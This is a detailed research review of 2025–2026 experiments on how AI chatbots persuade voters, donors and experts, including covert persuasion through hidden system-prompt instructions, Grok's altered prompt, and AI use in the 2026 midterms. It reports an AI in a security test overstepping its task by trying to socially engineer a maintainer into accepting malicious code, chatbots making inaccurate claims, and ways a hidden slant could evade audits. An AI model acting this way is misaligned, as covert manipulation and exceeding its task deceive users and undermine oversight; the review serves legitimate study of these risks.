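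A fourth experiment, with about 500 people, was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot that supported the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable to it than a control group, although the sample was small and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters who heard the case against it moved 5.6 points the other way. Among people with milder views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against it.

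Kalla and Broockman's explanation for weak campaign effects would predict this order. By late 2024 nearly every American had an opinion of Trump, while few people had thought about the ballot measure on psychedelics, which had no party label. Mark Carney had become leader of Canada's Liberal Party only weeks before the election. But the samples and timing also differed between countries, so the comparison can't establish why the effects differed.

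Facts mattered here too. When the researchers forbade the chatbot to use facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. In Poland they also tested a chatbot without personalisation, and its effect was 1.6 points smaller. The interval runs from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger, so this experiment is much less informative about personalisation than the *Science* study.

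The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts and mostly did, but in all three countries those arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that imbalances in what the models "know" may lead to unevenly distributed errors even when developers ask for honesty.

### Votes, turnout and the following month

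A shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale may not change a vote. In the peer reviews that *Nature* published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee noted that moving from 100 to 98 means little and asked how many people had switched sides. The results on vote intention partly answer this question. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. These are stated intentions, and another referee pointed out that nobody had measured what participants did.

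The US chatbots also made people more inclined to vote, but only if they already supported the chatbot's candidate. Among supporters not already certain to vote, talking with their own candidate's chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points compared with talking with the opponent's. The opponent's chatbot did not discourage them from voting. In Canada, the researchers found no overall effect on the likelihood of voting, and in Poland they found one only among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski.

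The researchers contacted the participants again more than a month after the US conversations and reported that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this figure depends on the method. Their preregistered analysis tested whether the people whose answers had changed most during the conversation were still the furthest from their starting point. That comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, because people may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to which chatbot they talked to. Comparing everyone who had the pro-Trump chatbot with everyone who had the pro-Harris one is more direct. By that measure, about a quarter of the effect remained, or 0.75 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

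Lin and colleagues defend their choice with simulations in which the direct comparison detected a real lasting effect only 41% of the time. This is a good reason not to conclude that the effect vanished, but it doesn't show that a third of it survived. The *Science* study is better evidence of persistence, since its initial effects were larger and easier to track. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

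### Newer models and a telephone voice

The *Nature* researchers compared their results with those of advertisements from earlier studies, and Czarnek told Science in Poland that the chatbots' effect was roughly four times as large. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such comparisons mix different participants and settings. They compared chatbots directly with a campaign-style video as part of two survey experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

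In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which used an older Claude model, found no significant difference between persuasion by chatbots and by humans.

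A second comparison is less reliable. The video against raising the minimum wage failed to play, so the researchers used an estimate from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate of the video's effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had newer models argue against each participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The estimates overlap considerably, but Claude also came first and Grok last in the first experiment. These figures are based on how many people moved into or out of support, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts on a 0–100 scale in the *Science* study.

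Chen, Kalla and Le also tried the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, and overall it gave no advantage. It appeared to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Larger changes of opinion were associated with the chatbot urging some action, such as signing a petition, but not with it giving more sources and numbers. However, a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone it is already persuading. Chen, Kalla and Le also doubt that Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of facts by banning them, because the ban could make the chatbot worse in other ways. The *Science* study's emphasis on information may therefore apply to the models of its time but not to persuasive AI in general.

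In a late-2026 experiment in the journal *PNAS*, an AI telephoned about 4,300 American adults and argued with them about spending on either defence or help for the poor. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University connected speech software to GPT-4o and used 14 synthetic voices. In calls of two to three minutes, the AI asked for the person's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one.

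Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that opinions moved, on average, in the direction the AI argued for, and moved more on defence than on help for the poor. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a male voice would be more convincing, and it made no meaningful difference. Dolan gives no figure for the average shift, so it is unclear how a call compares with a typed conversation. Participants knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, and a campaign that rang people without warning would presumably face many more hang-ups.

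All the models in these experiments are at least a year old, and the telephone experiment used one from 2024. If training has continued to make models more persuasive, current ones could exceed all of these results.

### Agreeing to talk

These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation on someone who has agreed to talk with an AI. That is narrower than the effect of releasing a persuasive chatbot into a country. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe most research on AI persuasion as studying attitude change "under enforced exposure".

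Some participants may not have known what they were agreeing to. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that people in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's own supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. The participants learned afterwards that it had been trying to change their preferences. People may be less guarded with a chatbot they think is neutral than with one they know belongs to a campaign, so the US result might overstate how much a campaign's chatbot would persuade even those willing to use it.

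Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary attention perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Long conversations full of information changed opinions most, but it "remains unclear" whether people would sustain them outside a survey, where they may have no interest in politics and plenty of other things to do. Participants kept chatting well beyond the required two turns, which is mildly encouraging for a would-be persuader. This shows that people often continue a conversation once they have started it, but not that they would start one without being paid.

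The difference matters a great deal for mass persuasion. At the 0.9% take-up that Chen, Kalla and colleagues got from their advertisements on Meta's platforms, the average chatbot in the *Science* study would shift average opinion across the whole audience by about 0.08 points, and the most persuasive combination would shift it by 0.14. Doubling the take-up would raise the average chatbot's effect to 0.17 points, a bigger gain than from all the improvements in model, training, prompt and personalisation together. These figures assume that volunteers respond as paid participants do, which may well be false, as in the tram example.

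*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

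## Chatbots against expert debaters and professional canvassers

Early comparisons between chatbots and human persuaders mostly used people with little training and little to gain. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ordinary Americans try to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The chatbot was more persuasive in both directions. The most persuasive humans earned an extra £10, but none were chosen for their skill. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of seven studies that found AI about as persuasive as humans on average.

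Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots against stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

### The opponents and their preparation

The first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A computer randomly assigned each one on arrival to a human persuader, a persuasive AI or a neutral control conversation. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The two sides took turns writing messages, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

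The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They had instructions to supply plenty of information, the strategy that had changed attitudes most in the 2025 experiments. The human persuaders in these three experiments were:

- 132 laypeople chosen at random from Prolific.
- 87 laypeople who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament. After each round they learned only whether they had advanced.
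- 56 world championship debaters. Each held about five practice conversations, or an hour and a half in total, without any feedback on how persuasive they had been.
- 43 debaters who had also used a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look back over their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.
- 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

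The experts' advantages also included choosing their issues, researching them beforehand and competing for cash bonuses of £1,000.

### How far ahead the AI was

Across the two experiments with laypeople and debaters, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control conversation. It beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points overall, or by 6.0 points counting only AI conversations from the same experiment. It also beat both groups of laypeople, who were less persuasive than the debaters.

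The professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5). The AI moved it 5.9 points more (4.3 to 7.5), making it nearly twice as persuasive. But fundraising canvassers usually talk to people in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

After coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. Coaching may have helped a little, but the earlier 6.0-point gap comes from a different experiment, so the change could have other causes.

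No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. This is weaker evidence about exceptional people than it seems, because each uncoached debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely. In their model, the researchers found no differences among these debaters beyond what chance would produce, but the study could easily have missed a debater who was better than the AI.

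The humans were no more persuasive when they used a more personal style than when they relied mainly on facts. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and the AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points. Broockman and Kalla's deep canvassing used a similar approach with some success, but on doorsteps, where people could see and hear who was listening to them.

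### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI wrote much longer messages than the debaters and sent them almost instantly. To find out whether this explained its lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version in which they delayed each reply by about a minute and a half and told the models to write roughly as much as a debater would. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it every day until the overall average length matched the debaters'.

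| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

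The number of claims also tracked persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, accounting for 89% of the variation. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more.

Whether the claims were true made little difference. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

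The researchers assigned the slowed-down AI at random, so it is good evidence that pace and length matter. The evidence that the number of claims explains this is weaker, because they did not randomise that number and had only 13 groups to compare. Slowing the AI down also changed pace and length together, and waiting a minute and a half for a short reply may put people off whatever the reply contains.

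Some of the humans' slowness came from the experiment's rules. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional at work could paste in prepared answers, which might close part of the gap.

### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, human and AI persuaders tried to get people to donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, each participant received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to donate.

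Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The study's estimate that the AI was more than three times as effective is uncertain, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), is much better established. The AI got 6 more people in every 100 to donate, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each.

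The stakes were tiny, and participants were donating from a bonus they had only just received. Still, the AI's relative lead was larger for donations than for opinions. The cause, the model and the instructions all differed from the earlier experiments, and any of these could explain the larger lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments of April 2026 involved 14,779 UK adults and covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and pig welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Even in the second, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Effects on opinion and on signing were almost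 unrelated in these experiments.

The chatbot versions that people said they learned more from also tended to increase support for the petition more, with a correlation of about 0.86. The correlation between learning and the effect on signing was about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few versions.

The second experiment tested eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6, and getting them to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. These differences are small compared with those for opinions, where the weakest strategy had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations) and the strongest moved support by 0.25.

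The AIs that beat the debaters used this fact-heavy strategy, so we can't infer from their lead in changing opinions whether they would also be better at getting people to act.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back. For the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated their issues again, five to ten months after the conversations:

| Effect on opinion, in points | Immediately | At the follow-up | 95% confidence interval at the follow-up |
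|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up. The AI still led the humans, but by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The 2025 experiments in *Science* found that around two-fifths of the effect remained after one month, so opinions may well keep drifting back after that. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return for it as those who had talked with a human.

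People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

This decay matters more to a persuader who needs votes on a fixed date than to one who needs a signature the same day. A campaign could talk to people repeatedly, but none of these experiments tested whether doing so makes the effect last.

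### A minister or a general as the listener

Suppose a defence minister rates a proposal to give an AI control of some military system at 30 out of 100. If the minister responded like the average participant, one conversation would raise the rating to 44, which is still opposition, and within a year it would fall back to about 32. A minister who started at 48 might end up in favour. The petition chatbots mainly moved existing supporters to sign, so an AI that could choose its target might do better to find an official who agrees but hasn't acted yet than to convert an opponent.

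A minister may well respond differently from the average participant. Participants were volunteers who were paid about £12 an hour to read, and they had no responsibility for the policies they discussed. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the research, rightly limits the finding to "short text conversations", in which it says AI can outperform human experts.

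An AI that persuades by giving more information also needs a listener who takes it all in. At 294 words a message, six turns come to nearly 1,800 words. A busy minister is more likely to get a one-page summary from an adviser. A summary that cut 37 claims to a dozen would reduce the AI's case about as much as the researchers did when they slowed it down. Advisers can also check the claims, which participants seem to have rarely managed. If a ministry caught an AI making things up, it would presumably trust the rest of the message less.

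How much this matters depends on why making many claims is persuasive, which the experiments don't settle. If people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, a specialist in the subject should be harder to impress. A longer list may also be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener. If so, an AI that already knew which argument would appeal to a particular general could leave out the others. Officials can also respond to information, as some Brazilian mayors did when they adopted a policy after hearing the research on it.

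The persuaders and participants were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. A general's own chief of staff may be a much tougher opponent than a champion debater. AIs could also argue on both sides. The researchers point out that a company supplying the models could then favor one side by deciding which positions they will argue for.

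The general's staff would already know an AI assistant they use every day, however, and expertise may offer little protection against it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed data with an AI coding agent and advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or close an advisory service. For each of four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

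Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Deferring to the agent was reasonable, since only 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But most specialists didn't seem to notice how much they had deferred. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

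The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its stated preference shifted the specialists' advice by a statistically insignificant 17 percentage points. Yet its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So an AI might influence a minister by helping the analysts who prepare the briefing, without ever arguing with the minister.

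The specialists were choosing between two reasonable options for a fictional cooperative, and they may have gone along with the agent without agreeing with it. They might have resisted more if the agent had pushed for something they thought was wrong. Some evidence also suggests that expertise helps people resist persuasion. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who knew less about investing felt more influenced by an AI's advice than people who knew more, and they moved further towards it. But the differences in how far they moved were small, and not all of them were statistically significant.

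Persuaders also need people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Although chatbots are nearly free to use, replacing human persuaders with them saves only a quarter to a half because a campaign still has to pay for voters' attention. It normally can't buy a general's attention.

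Less prominent decision-makers are easier to reach. In the summer of 2026, a model in one of AISI's own tests went beyond what it was supposed to do to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code through social engineering. Maintainers routinely consider contributions from strangers, so the model didn't need an introduction.

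## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot

People already use popular chatbots for recipes, homework and work emails, so a company that runs one doesn't have to buy their attention. The company could add a political goal to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and users wouldn't see the change.

Something like this happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began to bring up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. It lectured one user about this claim after a question about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It did the same to a computer scientist who had posted a photo from a dog show,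 according to Newsday (2025). xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification".

This was ineffective as persuasion. Users noticed quickly, and the replies, some of which didn't endorse the claim, stopped within hours. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes one in which Grok claimed to be sceptical of "both narratives". A subtler instruction might have gone unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who cite the episode, ran an experiment to find out how much such an instruction could achieve.

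### The assistant and its instruction

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. They got free use of a purpose-built assistant with web search, voice conversations and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For about four weeks they used it without hearing any argument about universal basic income (UBI), and their trust in it grew. The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 people who were still active into three groups:

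- For 1,422 people, the assistant covertly argued against their existing view of UBI for eight weeks.
- Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant.
- The remaining 632 also kept the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

The model had a covert instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only if they fitted naturally.

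Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it gave the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. UBI also isn't firmly tied to either party, since politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and few Americans have strong feelings about it. If Kalla and Broockman are right about why campaigns fail, opinions on such an issue should be easier to change than a vote for president.

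### How little persuasion people received

Even so, the chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade people. After five weeks it had raised UBI with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added a lead story to everyone's daily digest and, a week later, added suggested conversation starters, both chosen to create openings for the topic. By the end, UBI had come up with 60% of the group, but in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

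Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Across the covert group, the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person over the eight weeks, or 2.7 among people who had at least one such conversation. The sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

The chatbot had too few openings to bring up UBI, and it also passed up most of those it had. The researchers estimate that each participant had about 18 conversations in which it might have mentioned UBI, and it did so in 11% of them. In tests before the launch, a chatbot with the same instruction mentioned UBI in response to roughly a quarter of real opening messages. A less restrained chatbot could have raised UBI far more often with the same users.

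### Why the overt conversation worked ten times better

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 SD and 21 points for the overt conversation. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 for the covert effect and from 0.31 to 0.41 for the overt one. The covert result is statistically significant only because the researchers had committed to a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction.

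The models did persuade people in a separate survey experiment with 1,000 participants, where one conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Something about the covert setting explains the different result, and low exposure is the obvious candidate.

If the covert instruction affected only the 60% who saw UBI come up, its average effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

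That is still about a sixth of the overt effect. The estimate comes from people whose conversations happened to turn to money or work, who may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. Velez and colleagues' slightly higher figure of 0.068 SD counts only people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Its interval runs from zero to 0.136, so even the top end is well below the overt effect.

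Timing probably explains some of the rest. Participants answered the questions about UBI straight after the overt conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers chose the subgroup after the fact, using people's behaviour during the experiment. But it is consistent with the effect of each mention fading quickly.

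The remaining gap in persuasive effect is about two and a half times, and the covert message was a quarter as long as the other. Persuasion presumably doesn't rise in proportion to length, but the covert message may still have been weak mainly because it was short.

Velez and colleagues doubt that more frequent mentions would have helped. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the first group was no more persuaded. However, this test had little chance of finding a difference. If the overall effect came from 1.2 conversations per person, one extra conversation would have added only about 0.03 SD. The experiment was barely large enough to detect an effect of that size in the whole sample,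 let alone between thirds of it. It also doesn't show what 10 or 20 such conversations would do.

### A more forceful instruction

The same researchers also tried a stronger prompt in a side experiment, and its results look quite different. It ran for nine days in July 2026, before the UBI experiment began. They randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two instructions for the assistant, which applied whenever social media came up. One was to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms, turn objections back towards the benefits, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other was to give a balanced account.

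| When participants answered | Difference between the groups, in SD |
|---|---|
| While the instructions were active | 0.17 |
| Three weeks later | 0.10 |
| Five to eight weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| At the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended | 0.03 |

The immediate effect was five times that of eight weeks of restrained persuasion about UBI, and nearly half that of the overt conversation. This suggests that the UBI effect was small partly because that prompt kept the persuasion restrained. A chatbot can make a long, one-sided case covertly if the user has already brought up the subject.

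The researchers hadn't preregistered the side experiment, though, and some of the difference may have come from the balanced assistant telling people about harms they hadn't considered. The changes were also mostly in factual beliefs. People became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider social media harmful. The effect on the one policy question, whether to ban social media for children under 16, was 0.045 SD and not statistically significant. That is close to the UBI result, which also concerned a policy. Covert persuasion may be better at changing people's factual beliefs than their policy preferences.

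### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Tadepalli reached a similar view shortly before Velez and colleagues, calling the conditions in such studies "easy-mode persuasion", but he deliberately did not consider an AI that controls a platform.

At the 0.9% take-up that Chen and colleagues got from their advertisements, an overt conversation that shifted participants by 0.36 SD would shift the average across everyone who saw the advertisement by about 0.003 SD. The covert instruction shifted the average across its whole audience by ten times as much. Survey results therefore exaggerate what the owner of an established chatbot could do much less than what a campaign could do with a chatbot it has to advertise.

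The experiment's design made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, so they probably gave the chatbot more openings than ordinary users would. The researchers had also added features to steer people towards the economy. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on an issue with clear party lines.

Other features made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the prompt, while a company could also train the model to persuade, as the 2025 experiments did with some success. It could also choose which sources the chatbot relies on, push many issues in the same political direction, and continue for years. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the persuasion started, and familiarity may matter. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that people became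 slightly more inclined to take a chatbot's advice with each session. In the UBI experiment, the effect looked larger among people who trusted the platform (0.060 SD against 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall effect was so small that the researchers cancelled their planned second follow-up, so there is no direct evidence of how long it lasted.

A company would also have more room to persuade users who raise politics themselves. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which chatbots with a partisan slant shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget, even against their own party's leanings. Recognising the bias gave people little protection. But such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for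 one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The people who start political conversations are probably the politically engaged, whose minds are hardest to change.

Scale could make up for some of this. If 50 million voters used a chatbot, a shift of one percentage point would be 500,000 people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. But their one-point estimate is very uncertain, and it concerns a policy that few people care about. Nobody has measured how the same treatment would affect a vote for president.

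### Getting caught

A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. Even the restrained chatbot aroused some suspicion. The covert group rated it 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade me" and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt chatbot scored 1.55 and 1.28 SD higher than a neutral one on the same two questions. All participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more watchful than ordinary users. The covert group's suspicion did the platform little harm during the eight weeks, since they sent about as many messages as everyone else and reported trusting it about as much.

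Outsiders can also check a chatbot by asking it the same questions over time and comparing the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that users complained in July 2025 that a new system prompt had tilted Grok to the right. *The New York Times* tested this by putting 41 political questions to Grok under each of xAI's past prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). The audit detected the changes and also showed that prompts steer a model's politics imprecisely.

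This kind of audit is easier when a company publishes its prompts, as xAI promised to do after the May episode. If a company trained the slant into the model, or applied it only to some users, auditors would need to know which questions to ask and which users' accounts to ask them from.

An AI or a small group might not need to own the company to use this channel, either. xAI said one employee got around its review process and changed what Grok told everyone on X. The easiest way to reach millions of users may be to persuade one person with access to the prompt.

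## AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterms and in influence operations

American campaigns used AI before the November 2026 midterm elections mainly to make advertisements and to run chatbots that exchanged text messages with voters. The text conversations are much closer to what the persuasion experiments tested, but the data on the advertisements is better.

### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That is more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 election cycle, which implies that the 2024 total was at most about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements.

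Most of this money was spent late in the cycle. In early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 164 ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220, which had cost $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). These figures are minimums, because the project can only count ads it recognises as AI-made. Still, the known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of spending on political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

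KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes some of the best-known examples, from the Senate race in Texas. Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, released a clip of a synthetic Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Cornyn replied with an AI-generated video of Paxton. A few days before Cornyn's reply, the Republicans' national Senate committee had released a video of a synthetic James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, reading out his own old social media posts. Of the three, only Paxton's clip had a disclosure, in small print. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

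Talarico was among the candidates campaigns deepfaked most, but he won the seat. After heavy losses, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

These advertisements are a poor test of AI's persuasive ability. "AI-generated" means that a campaign used AI to make the pictures, but a person may still have chosen the argument. The viewer gets a short video either way, and the average political advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' experiments barely affected votes. AI might help more by predicting which advertisements will work. Republicans have used Aaru, a platform that simulates pools of voters and predicts how they will respond to an advertisement, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Its users' praise isn't evidence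 that its predictions are accurate.

### Conversations by text message

In a typical texting campaign, a vendor gives a chatbot the candidate's biography, positions and past remarks. A person usually writes the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. One chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, so a campaign may find it useful even if it persuades nobody. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI".

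Few voters reply. Tadepalli, citing the CBS News report, gives the figures for one campaign: 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A vendor gave higher figures to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*

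| Who reported the figures | Share who replied | Share of repliers who kept going |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 0.9% | Not given |
| A midterm campaign | 1.7% | 10–20%, for an hour or more |
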